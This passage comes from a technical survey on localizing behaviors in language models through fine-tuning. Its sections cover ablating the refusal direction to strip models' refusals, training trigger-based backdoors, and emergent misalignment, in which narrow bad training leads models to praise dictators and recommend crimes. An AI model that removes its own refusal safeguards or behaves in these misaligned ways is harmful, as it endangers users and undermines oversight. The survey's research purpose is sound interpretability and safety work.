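| Random mask, 0.001% of OPT-13b | about 130,000 | about 130,000 | 80 |
| TinyLoRA on Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | billions | 196 |

Only the LoRA update is confined to one place, although it trains hundreds of times as many numbers as TinyLoRA.

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) found in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* that reinforcement learning also works with random masks in two small sizes of Qwen2.5. They randomly selected 1% of the entries in every parameter table and trained only those, on mathematics or on sorting names. Nearly all of the 20 masks they tried matched or beat full training, though any two shared only about 0.5% of their combined parameters. If successful training showed where an ability is implemented, these results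 would place the same ability in 20 almost entirely separate sets of weights.

On every task and model they tested, Adewuyi and colleagues got better results from training a random 1% of the parameters than from training the same number in only the first layer or only the last. This suggests that spreading a small change out helps, though the first and last layers may give poor access to the behavior, and the comparison didn't include a middle layer. Matrix type does not seem to be a natural way to group parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* found that sharing trained parameters among all matrices at a similar depth worked better than sharing them among matrices of the same type.

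### Does training select abilities the model already has?

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each hold 208 bits, far too few to store solutions to GSM8K's 7,500 training problems or a method for solving them. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* suggests that the model already has the knowledge and only has to change its style, such as by writing longer answers. In its experiments, models with larger updates tended to write longer answers and earn higher rewards. Larger models also needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance, as one would expect if they had more ability to draw on.

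*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues for the same view with a different kind of evidence. It examines models trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms and finds that, in each case, only a small fraction of token positions carry the useful signal. On this account, training changes the model's choice at a few points in a solution and leaves the rest mostly unchanged.

It is less clear what training selects. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* warns that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining, in which case a small update might partly help it recall them. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Kulkarni and colleagues likewise found gains of at most 1.9 points when training up to four numbers in the base versions of Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and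 DeepSeek-7B. Prior exposure could explain this difference between model families, but so could other differences in pretraining or architecture. The evidence also comes almost entirely from mathematics.

Even if selection is the right explanation, the selected ability could be anywhere in the frozen weights, as with other small edits.

### The training signal matters too

Training just 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning, but only to 83% with supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Both methods could change the same parts of the same model, so the difference comes from the training.

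*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* explains this by how much information the model must absorb under each method. Supervised training penalizes every token that differs from the worked solution, including arbitrary choices of wording. A very small update has too little capacity for all of that, and the loss doesn't favor the part that makes answers correct. Reinforcement learning only marks each of the model's solutions right or wrong. Four attempts per problem therefore provide at most four bits per round, all about correctness.

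A search without gradients supports the idea that so little information can be enough. Kulkarni and colleagues let an algorithm propose values for the trained parameters, counted how many of 256 problems the model then solved, and used the counts, each carrying about eight bits, to choose the next values. With four parameters, this raised the MATH-500 score of the base Qwen2.5-7B by 10.3 points, compared with 6.9 for gradient-based reinforcement learning.

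Xu and Zhang's results also fit, although they used supervised training. When they trained only 0.001% of their smallest model's parameters, or about 1,250, it still scored 84.7 on SST-2, compared with 88.1 after full fine-tuning. On SQuAD, however, the score fell from 62.4 to 41.9. An SST-2 answer is a choice between two labels, while a SQuAD answer is a phrase. Supervised training may therefore need a large update only when its targets contain a lot of detail.

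Another explanation, from Adewuyi and colleagues, is that each step of reinforcement learning keeps the model close to its current behavior, so only a few directions of change matter and almost any random subset of parameters can produce them. They estimate about 44 such directions for one model and task. But performance fell sharply at around 49,000 trainable parameters, far more than 44, so the theory may explain why many subsets work but not how large a subset has to be.

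The comparison on GSM8K doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the two kinds of training differ in more than the amount of information. Reinforcement learning uses text the model wrote, while the supervised training used worked solutions from elsewhere. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* acknowledges that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently. If supervised training of 13 parameters on the model's own correct solutions worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning, the source of the text would be the main factor.

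Training a component may fail because of the training signal or the optimizer. A claim about whether training can install a behavior in a component therefore has to name the component, the training signal and the optimizer.

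## Does a suspected location work better than a random one?

If a behavior is located in one component, training that component should work better than training one chosen at random. Wang and Veitch tested this for truthful answers in Alpaca-7B. Random components often did as well as the suspected ones when training determined the edit, though they did far worse when a simple formula determined it.

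### Choosing the suspected heads

The suspicion came from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which used TruthfulQA to develop a method for making models more truthful. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers. The researchers ran a model on a question followed by an answer and recorded each attention head's output at the last token. For every head, they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best one in LLaMA-7B, for a head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out examples.

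Li and colleagues then edited only the heads with the most accurate probes, adding a fixed vector to each head's output while the model wrote its answer. In the version that worked best, the vector pointed from the head's average output for false answers toward its average output for true ones. Its length depended on how much the head's output normally varied in that direction and on a strength the researcher set. The method raised Alpaca's truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%.

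Wang and Veitch repeated this with the 16 heads, out of 1,024, that had the highest probe accuracy. Their main score is the average truthfulness of the answers multiplied by their average informativeness, as judged by fine-tuned language models. A model that always answers "I have no comment" would get full marks for truthfulness because it is never wrong, but none for informativeness, so its score would be zero.

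For comparison, they drew 16 heads at random, calculated a vector for each in the same way and tried a range of strengths, repeating the whole procedure 16 times. The suspected heads scored significantly higher than the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By the usual standard, this is strong evidence that the suspected heads are special.

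### Why the formula favors the suspected heads

Wang and Veitch point out that the choices of heads and vectors rely on the same activations. If a head's outputs for true and false answers differ clearly, its probe is accurate and the difference between the two averages is a meaningful direction. If the outputs barely differ, the difference between the averages is mostly sampling noise, and the formula adds a nearly random vector.

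A random vector is unlikely to do anything useful. Each head's output in Alpaca-7B has 128 dimensions, so a random direction has an average absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with any given direction. Even if pushing a certain head in one particular direction would make the model truthful, the formula would almost certainly miss that direction unless the head's outputs already separated true answers from false ones. The comparison therefore shows that the formula works better at the suspected heads, but another way of finding the vector might work equally well at other heads.

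### Training the edit instead

To remove this bias, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location by training it. They arranged TruthfulQA into pairs, each with a question, a true answer and a false answer, and used 6,560 of them for training. The training method, IPO, compares the probabilities of the two answers. If π₀ is the original model and π the edited one, it tries to bring

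log [ (π(true) / π(false)) / (π₀(true) / π₀(false)) ]

close to a target of 1/(2τ), where the researcher chooses τ. They tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, which give targets from 5 down to 1. Suppose the original model thinks the false answer is four times as likely as the true one, a ratio of 0.25. A target of 1 would raise this ratio to about 0.68, so the false answer would still be more likely. A target of 5 would raise it to about 37.

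They first trained rank-1 updates to the attention output matrices of all 32 layers. This gave a nearly perfect trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness, far better than the formula had achieved, which they treated as the best result an edit could reach. They call this fine-tuning the entire model, but every other matrix stayed frozen, so it is a benchmark for editing the full set of output matrices.

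The next step was to restrict the edit to chosen heads. A rank-1 update to an output matrix W adds (a·o)b to the residual stream, where o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The vector b can point anywhere in the stream, so it doesn't belong to any head. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced b with Wb, which splits into one part per head:

(a·o) Σ_h W_h b_h

Here W_h is the part of the output matrix that multiplies the output of head h. To edit only some heads, they set b_h to zero for all the others.

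At the 16 suspected heads, the trained edit did much better than the formula and about as well as training all the output matrices. But edits trained at the same random sets of heads where the formula had failed were often as effective as those at the suspected heads. Overlap can't explain this, because a random set of 16 heads contains on average only 0.25 suspected heads.

Both comparisons used the same heads and differed only in how the edit was found, so the first result reflected the formula at least as much as the heads. However, "often" means that some random sets may have done worse, and Wang and Veitch give a p-value for the first comparison but not for the second. They also used a learning rate five times higher for 16 heads than for all heads, and twenty times higher for single heads. This is another case where a small edit needed a high learning rate to match a large one, though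 the higher rates don't favor the suspected heads over the random ones.

### Single heads

Editing sixteen heads may give training so much freedom that it could succeed almost anywhere, as in the small-edit objection discussed earlier. Wang and Veitch therefore trained edits at 24 randomly chosen heads, one head at a time. Five of these edits were as effective as training the full set of output matrices, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. If truthfulness were located in a single head, at most one of these five could be that head.

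Five of the 24 heads matched the best result. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 40%. Across the whole model, this would mean that somewhere between 95 and 415 heads can be trained to give the full effect. That is far too many for successful training to identify a location, but it is probably still a minority of the heads.

Success at a single head could therefore be more informative than in the earlier Bayesian example, where training succeeded 90% of the time at components that did not implement the behavior. If that rate is 21% instead, and the rate at components that do implement the behavior is still 95%, a success would raise the probability that the head implements truthfulness from 0.10 to 0.34. The starting probability of 0.10 assumes the researcher had a good reason to suspect the head. If exactly one of the 1,024 heads implemented truthfulness and the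 researcher picked a head at random, a success would raise the probability from 1 in 1,024 to only about 1 in 225.

The low probe accuracy of the five successful heads is also less surprising than it sounds, because 24 randomly chosen heads have about a 68% chance of including none of the 16 suspected ones. The experiment may therefore not have trained any suspected head on its own. It shows that training a head can succeed even when its probe is inaccurate. To find out whether heads with accurate probes succeed more often than the rest, one would have to train many of them one at a time.

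### How local is a one-head edit?

The formula for the trained edit restricts b, which determines what the edit writes, but not a, which determines when and how strongly it writes. The vector a has an entry for every number in o, so it can respond to all 32 heads in the layer.

Consider a layer with two heads that each output one number, o₁ and o₂, and let the output matrix be [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. The layer then writes (o₁, o₂) to the residual stream. Restricting the edit to head 1 means that b = (b₁, 0). Suppose training finds b = (1, 0) and a = (0, 1). The edit adds o₂ times (1, 0), and the layer writes (o₁ + o₂, o₂). The output matrix has become

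[[1, 1], [0, 1]]

The new entry is in the second column, which multiplies the output of head 2, and the column for head 1 is unchanged. An edit supposedly restricted to head 1 has therefore changed only what the layer does with head 2's output.

In Alpaca-7B, a one-head edit of this kind trains 4,096 numbers in a and 128 in b. Only 128 of those in a belong to the chosen head, and the other 97% belong to other heads in the layer. The only restriction is that the edit must write in a direction the chosen head could have written in. If the experiment followed the formula as written, "editing a single head" overstates how local the edit was. A successful edit at a head with a poor probe might have used information from another head with a good probe.

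The same applies to the sets of 16 heads. Sixteen random heads fall in about 13 layers on average, so a random edit could respond to roughly 410 of the 1,024 heads. If the suspected heads are spread over several layers, most random edits could probably respond to at least one of them.

A stricter version would also set the entries of a to zero for all other heads, leaving 256 trained numbers for a one-head edit. Another would replace a·o with a constant strength, so that the edit no longer depends on any head. Wang and Veitch mention this option but chose the adaptive strength to get closer to the best possible edit. Fewer random heads might succeed with either change.

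This weakens the evidence about heads much more than the evidence about matrices. Each one-head edit is a rank-1 change to a single output matrix, so it is strictly a case of fine-tuning one matrix. Unless all five successful heads are in the same layer, more than one output matrix can be trained to produce the full effect.

### Does the score matter?

The suspected heads kept a small advantage on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice score even with trained edits. This score measures how often the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones on a fixed list. Wang and Veitch suggest that the suspected heads may be special for what the model "knows", though not for what it writes, but they caution that this is not rigorous evidence either. A model can rank the true answer above the false ones and still write something else, because it may give all of them a very low probability.

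Heads chosen by the probes may do better on the multiple-choice score simply because the selection method resembles the score. The probes learned to separate the fixed answers in TruthfulQA, and the score uses the same kind of fixed answers. Either way, whether the suspected location beat a random one depended on both the type of edit and the score.

### A test on other tasks

Wang and Veitch studied one model and one behavior. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with Mistral-7B, but chose the location using circuit discovery, a search for the smallest set of components and connections that reproduces what the model does on a task. The components are individual matrices, such as the query matrix of one head. Chen, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 800 most critical components and froze everything else. For comparison, they fine-tuned 800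 random components with the same proportion of attention and MLP matrices.

On arithmetic, with science questions as a second task that the model was supposed to retain, training only the critical components and training only random ones both worked better than training every parameter. The critical components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. The models did not become better at arithmetic than they had been before fine-tuning, so this experiment is more about limiting damage than installing a new behavior.

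The critical components did slightly better than random ones when the aim was to make the model forget hazardous biological knowledge. The forgetting score, which is one minus the accuracy on the relevant questions, was 0.736 with critical components and 0.716 with random ones. Accuracy on the science questions was 0.457 with critical components and 0.441 with random ones. The forgetting scores were almost identical (0.955 and 0.952) when the aim was to unlearn a simple pattern-copying skill. The critical components also did better than random ones when Chen and colleagues allowed a larger circuit.

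They attribute these results to changes in the circuit during training. Some components matter for a task only after fine-tuning, so freezing them hinders training. They find that attention components shift more than MLP components, which would explain why the suspected location helped with factual knowledge. In a preliminary test, they fine-tuned the whole model and identified the resulting circuit, then returned to the original model and trained only the components in that circuit. This worked substantially better on arithmetic. So location can matter for training, but the original model's circuit did not indicate the useful location, and finding it required fine-tuning the whole model first.

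### Facts and the layers that seem to store them

Hase and colleagues asked whether editing a fact works better at the layers where the model seems to store it. They studied 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle", here 0.923.
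2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but at one token replace the outputs of a few adjacent MLP layers with those from the first run, and see how much of the probability returns.

If the probability rose to 0.462, the replaced layers would have restored half of what the noise removed, and the tracing effect would be 0.5. A large effect suggests that those layers carry information about the fact.

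Hase and colleagues then used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers. At layer 6, the default, a larger tracing effect went with a slightly less successful edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME succeeded almost completely at every tested layer except the last, so whether an edit was at the last layer probably accounts for most of the 94.7%, and little was left for tracing to explain. Other kinds of edit left more for tracing to explain, but the results were similar. The table shows the share of variance explained when the edit was ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, with a limit on how much each weight could change.

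| Aim of the edit | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Inject a false fact | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Make the model answer as it does with noise | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Erase the fact | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Strengthen the fact | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| Produce the fact from the noisy prompt | 69.7% | 72.4% |

Across all five aims and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance than the choice of layer alone. That maximum came from fine-tuning five layers for the last aim, a task with little practical use that Hase and colleagues designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. Even there, tracing accounted for less than a tenth of the variance that the choice of layer had left unexplained.

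Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work at many layers because each fact is spread across them, so that every edit hits part of it. They used 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and the result hardly changed. They hypothesize that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. An edit at one layer could then override what other layers contribute. The experiments used short English prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters.

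Tracing can still be a good guide to which layers are best to edit on average. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In the other, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because editing kept working well in later layers where the tracing effects had declined. The high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because they asked whether tracing a particular fact helps to choose the layer for editing that fact.

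A weak link between tracing and editing could also mean that tracing finds the wrong place. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem because they knew which weights stored the data, and targeting those weights made erasure more robust. The benefit is less certain when the correct weights are unknown. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, challenge the assumption that restricting unlearning to selected parameters makes it effective.

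### When a removed behavior comes back

Removing a behavior seems to reveal more about its location than installing it does. If a model stops refusing harmful requests after someone changes certain weights, it is natural to infer that refusal depended on them. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to such edits when training continues.

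They used five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. To find a refusal direction d, they compared the models' average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then changed the matrices that write to the residual stream so that these no longer wrote along d:

W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

For example, if d = (1, 0) and W = [[2, 1], [3, 4]], the edited matrix is [[0, 0], [3, 4]]. The three Llama models received this full edit at every layer, while the other two received weaker edits that varied by layer. A second kind of edit shortened answers by strengthening a direction associated with brevity.

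Each edited model then went through ordinary training in two separate runs. One run used supervised training on OpenOrca, a general collection of questions and answers in which about 0.1% of the answers are refusals. The other used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate model scores the answers. Both runs could change all parameters. With five models and two edits, this gave 20 runs. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

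| Model | Original | After the edit | Then supervised training | Or then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

Supervised training undid 69% of the edit's effect on refusal on average, while RLHF undid only 2%. The two methods used different data and settings, so the gap doesn't show that one generally preserves edits better. The refusals in the supervised data probably explain much of the recovery. Roughly 260 of the 262,144 examples were refusals, which seems few for learning to refuse from scratch. Glass and colleagues suggest that the models may have reused refusal mechanisms they already had.

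The simplest explanation would be that training restored the old weights. To check this, Glass and colleagues measured how much of the edit the later training had reversed. In the example above, the edit replaced the first row, (2, 1), with zeros. If training changed the row to (0.2, 0.1), it would have reversed 10% of the edit. If training changed it to (0.1, −0.2), it would have reversed none of the edit, because this row is perpendicular to the old one. The matrix would write along d again, but in response to different inputs.

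In the real models, training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run and 0.09% on average, so refusal could return almost completely while the edit stayed in place. Removing refusal by editing those weights shows that the model relied on them at the time, but not that refusal has to depend on them.

Glass and colleagues also compared, across the 20 runs, how much of the behavior returned with how much of the original strength along d returned. The correlation was 0.23 and not significant (p = 0.32). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only 20 runs the 95% confidence interval extends from about −0.24 to 0.61, and the runs are not independent, since each model appears four times. Refusal also recovered most in the run with the largest reversal, SOLAR-10.7B after supervised training. The tiny size of the reversals is much better evidence than the lack of a significant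 correlation.

It remains unclear how refusal came back. The measurements cover only the attention output matrices and the MLP down projections, so changes to the query, key and value matrices could also have contributed. Training also changed what the edited matrices wrote along d by 2.9 times as much as along a random direction. After supervised training of the models with the refusal edit, this change was about 2% as large as what the original matrices wrote along d. Such a small change might still restore refusal through d if it responds mainly to harmful requests and later layers amplify it. Glass and colleagues expect that the restored refusal does not depend on d, but testing this would require removing d again after the training.

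## What does a one-layer adapter learn when it works?

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined successfully trained adapters on a single MLP matrix and found that they mostly added one direction to the model's activations. The behavior these adapters produced, out-of-context reasoning, looks much more sophisticated. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the model's context window (the text it is processing). In the tasks below, the conclusion follows from many training examples taken together, and no single example states it.

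### Four tasks and one matrix

Wang and colleagues took their tasks from earlier studies. The last two come from *Connecting the Dots* (2024).

- In the risk task, the model learns to choose, for example, a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. The data never label an option as risky. The test is whether the model then describes itself as risk-seeking. Another version trains the model to play safe.
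- In the backdoor task, the model learns to take risks only when the prompt contains a trigger. The test is whether it reports having a backdoor.
- In the location task, a codename such as "City 12345" stands for a real city, and the model learns how far and in which direction other cities lie. The test is whether it can name the city and answer questions about it.
- In the function task, six random letters stand for a function such as f(x) = 3x + 2. The model might learn that an input of 4 gives 14. The test is whether it can describe the function in words or code.

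Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B. In the one-layer version, they trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on the down projection of one MLP layer, then repeated this at other layers. In the all-layer version, they trained adapters on the up, gate and down projections of every layer.

### Which layers worked

On the risk task, adapters on single layers from about 20 to 30 did about as well as the all-layer version, with a peak near layer 22. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a similar pattern for rank-4 adapters. The all-layer version made the trained choice about 97% of the time on held-out examples, and so did adapters on single layers from about 18 to 28. The one-layer adapters generalized slightly less well to questions about the model itself. So an adapter on any one of roughly ten layers can install the behavior, at least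 as measured by which option the model chooses.

Adapters worked at different layers in the other tasks. For f(x) = 3x + 2, they worked throughout the early and middle layers, and layer 2 was the best. For a codename that stood for Tokyo, only adapters at layers 14 to 16 achieved much accuracy, and layer 15 was the best.

The adapters' success at layer 2 for functions, layer 15 for cities and layer 22 for risk could partly reflect where a change can still affect the answer, so it doesn't necessarily show where the model implements each behavior. The model has to connect a codename with its meaning at the codename's position, early enough for later attention layers to carry the result to the position where the model writes its answer. An adapter can add a preference for risk at the last position, just before the answer. This would explain why late layers fail on the function task, but not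 why Tokyo worked only in the middle of the model.

The all-layer adapters scored close to zero on the function and location tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that one-layer training does better because it avoids overfitting to the peculiarities of the training examples. The all-layer adapter could have expressed any solution the one-layer adapter found by leaving every other matrix unchanged, so it failed because training did not find such a solution. If failure to train a component successfully showed that it does not implement a behavior, this result would rule out all the MLP matrices together, including the one where training succeeded.

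### One direction out of 64

A rank-64 adapter can write in 64 independent directions. To see how many it used, Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors that the adapter added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage. They did this for every task except the backdoor task, using the best layer for each, and compared all 780 pairs among the 40 vectors. The absolute cosine similarity was almost always close to 1. It would have averaged about 0.10 if the vectors had spread evenly over 64 dimensions.

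Cosine similarity ignores length, and its absolute value also ignores sign. The vectors 3b, 0.2b and −b all have an absolute similarity of 1 with each other. The result shows that the adapter behaved like a rank-1 update, but not that it added a constant amount.

To find out whether a constant amount would do, Wang and colleagues extracted a vector from the adapter:

1. Record what the adapter adds at the last 20 tokens of a training example.
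2. Find the main direction of these 20 vectors, either with principal component analysis or by scaling each to length 1 and averaging them.
3. Set the length to the average amount that the adapter adds along this direction.
4. Remove the adapter and add the vector to the original model.

On the function task, the extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalized less well overall. Some of the adapter's variation between tokens was probably useful, or 20 tokens were too few for a good estimate.

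The researchers then trained a vector directly, without an adapter. On the risk task, they added it only at the last token before the answer, and on the function and location tasks, only at the codename. These vectors matched or beat the adapters on every test except the backdoor one. The comparison slightly favors the vectors because the researchers chose where to add them, while an adapter has to respond differently to the codename by itself.

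In the function task, the vector is the same whether the input is 4 or 40, so it cannot compute 3x + 2. It can at most indicate which function the codename stands for, and the frozen layers must do any arithmetic.

In the backdoor task, Wang and colleagues added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, yet the model took risks almost exactly when the trigger was present. Since a constant vector cannot detect a trigger, they suggest that it changed the last token's queries so that frozen attention heads detected the trigger. When they replaced those queries at all layers with the original model's, the backdoor stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary. Neither the vector nor the adapter made the model report its backdoor, and with either one the model scored below the original on that test.

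The tokens closest to a trained vector can be a poor guide to the concept it represents. Wang and colleagues compared the extracted vectors with the output head's direction for each token. For the layer 22 vector that made the model play safe, the ten closest tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, but also "clarinet", which had the same score as "cautious" to two decimal places. The closest tokens for the Tokyo vector included "teger" and "URI", and none had an obvious connection with Tokyo, even though that vector came from the layer where the adapter worked best.

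### The same result at rank 1

If an adapter uses only one direction, rank 1 should be enough. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* with a rank-1 adapter on one MLP down projection. They trained models to make risky choices, to write insecure code, or to play a game in which the model has to get the other player to say a secret word. They then asked each model about its behavior, for example, whether it writes secure or insecure code. The table shows the share of answers they classified as self-aware.

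| Task | Model | Best layer | Rank-1 adapter | All-layer adapter | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma-2-9B | 19 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 6 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Game, "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | 16 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Game, "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | 16 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The rank-1 adapter matched the all-layer adapter on the first two tasks and did somewhat worse on the game. Reporting only the best layer slightly inflates the rank-1 results, since the all-layer results involved no such selection.

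"Self-awareness" may also be too strong a term for some of this. One question on the risk task asks whether the model prefers risk or safety and allows only a one-word answer. A vector that pushes the model toward the concept of risk would make it both choose gambles and answer "risk", without the model examining its own behavior.

### New seeds, new vectors

Wang and colleagues trained a vector for the same function five times, changing only the random seed. The resulting vectors had low cosine similarity with each other.

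A researcher who had trained only one of these vectors might have called it the model's own representation of the function. With another seed, the same researcher would have had equally good evidence for a quite different vector. All the vectors came from the same frozen model, so the differences between them are not properties of that model. At most, the model's own mechanism could correspond to something the vectors share.

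Wang and colleagues also tried to estimate the model's own representation of each concept. They averaged the activations for many uses of the real concept, such as "London" or "divide_by_four", and subtracted the activations for the codename. Adding this difference vector worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors hardly resembled it. The trained vector for a function was no closer to that function's difference vector than to those for other functions.

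The first-order formula for access suggests why training has so many solutions: any part of a vector that the later layers ignore can take any value. Wang and colleagues started each vector in a random direction and did not use weight decay, which would have gradually shrunk parts that served no purpose. Suppose each trained vector is the sum of the same useful part and a random part three times as long, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarity of two such vectors would be

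1 / (1 + 3²) = 0.1

Low similarity between the five trained vectors is therefore compatible with a single mechanism in the later layers. But it is evidence against the whole of any trained vector being that mechanism or part of it. One could test whether the vectors share a useful part by comparing the activations they produce several layers later, but Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

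Results from other models fit this account. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that many geometrically distinct vectors produce the same behavior, and concludes that behavior alone cannot show that a vector represents a particular concept. The choice of vector still matters, though. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which studies vectors trained by reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, tested three mutually perpendicular vectors at each of two middle layers. Accuracy fell with each additional vector, as we would expect if the frozen layers respond to only a few useful directions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same study found that vectors added at most layers caused similar average shifts at the final layer. The exception was a vector added at the last layer, where no frozen layers could transform it.

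Variation between seeds also weakens one of Bozoukov and colleagues' arguments. They found cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19 between vectors for risky choices and vectors for insecure code, and took this as a sign that each task has its own representation. But if two vectors for the same task can also be dissimilar, low similarity between tasks is weak evidence for that. Their transfer test is better evidence. Risk vectors produced scores of at most 0.22 on the questions about code, and code vectors produced scores of at most 0.11 on the questions about risk.

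### Do the later layers already use the concept?

Wang and colleagues offer a "fuzzy hypothesis" to explain the surprising generalization. They propose that the original model already represents the concept, such as risk, and that its circuits for various tasks use that representation. Training finds a vector that moves the activations toward the representation. The vector then affects every task that uses the concept, including tasks that never appeared in training.

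If this is right, the trained matrix supplies an input to a mechanism elsewhere. The success of constant vectors supports the hypothesis, but Wang and colleagues did not identify the circuits or show that the same circuits are active when a prompt mentions the real concept. The low similarity with the difference vectors also counts slightly against the hypothesis, although leftover random parts might explain it. Wang and colleagues studied one model, trained adapters only on MLP matrices and examined their outputs at one layer per task. They also found no task where an adapter generalized and a vector failed, since both failed on the backdoor test. We therefore can't tell whether some out-of-context reasoning needs more than a vector.

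*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tests a similar idea more directly for caving, in which a model gives in to a biasing cue in the prompt. The paper measures the average difference between the activations of the original Llama-3.1-8B and a fine-tuned version at one early layer, using prompts without any cue, then adds this difference to the original model. This raised the caving rate from 0.18 to 0.87 at layer 12 and 0.88 at layer 14. A random vector of similar length gave rates of 0.18 and 0.17 at those layers.

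The vector cannot contain information about a cue, because it comes from prompts that had none, so the original model's later layers must already have been able to find a cue and follow it. A second vector, which needed no training, was the average change in the original model's activations when eight ordinary turns of dialogue came before the prompt. It raised caving to 0.53 and 0.62. These results are good evidence that fine-tuning mostly triggered an ability the model already had, though the behavior is different from the ones Wang and colleagues studied.

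### Broad misconduct from a rank-1 adapter

Emergent misalignment is a more alarming kind of surprising generalization, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original case, in which researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations about other topics. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

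*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, extended the effect to models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites this line of work as showing that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to produce the effect, and adds that why the misalignment generalizes so broadly is still contested.

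Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a single rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice, then sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if another language model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply during training.

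Other parts of the earlier account were less well supported. Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp transition, seen as a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's vectors. Rao and colleagues saw a spike at step 200 of their first training phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment and did not recur in later phases. They also found that results depended on superficial features of the data, such as answer length. Forty examples of safe advice seemed to cure the model and protect it against further bad training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could make the cured model misaligned again.

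So the installation claim holds at rank 1. But a rank-1 adapter is too small to store separate bad advice about medicine, money and crime, so the frozen layers have to produce the different kinds of advice.

### What a shared direction shows

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares what happens inside models that became misaligned on different data. Subtracting a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned answers gives a misalignment direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosine similarities in that study were mostly above 0.8. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026), the study also showed that a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another.

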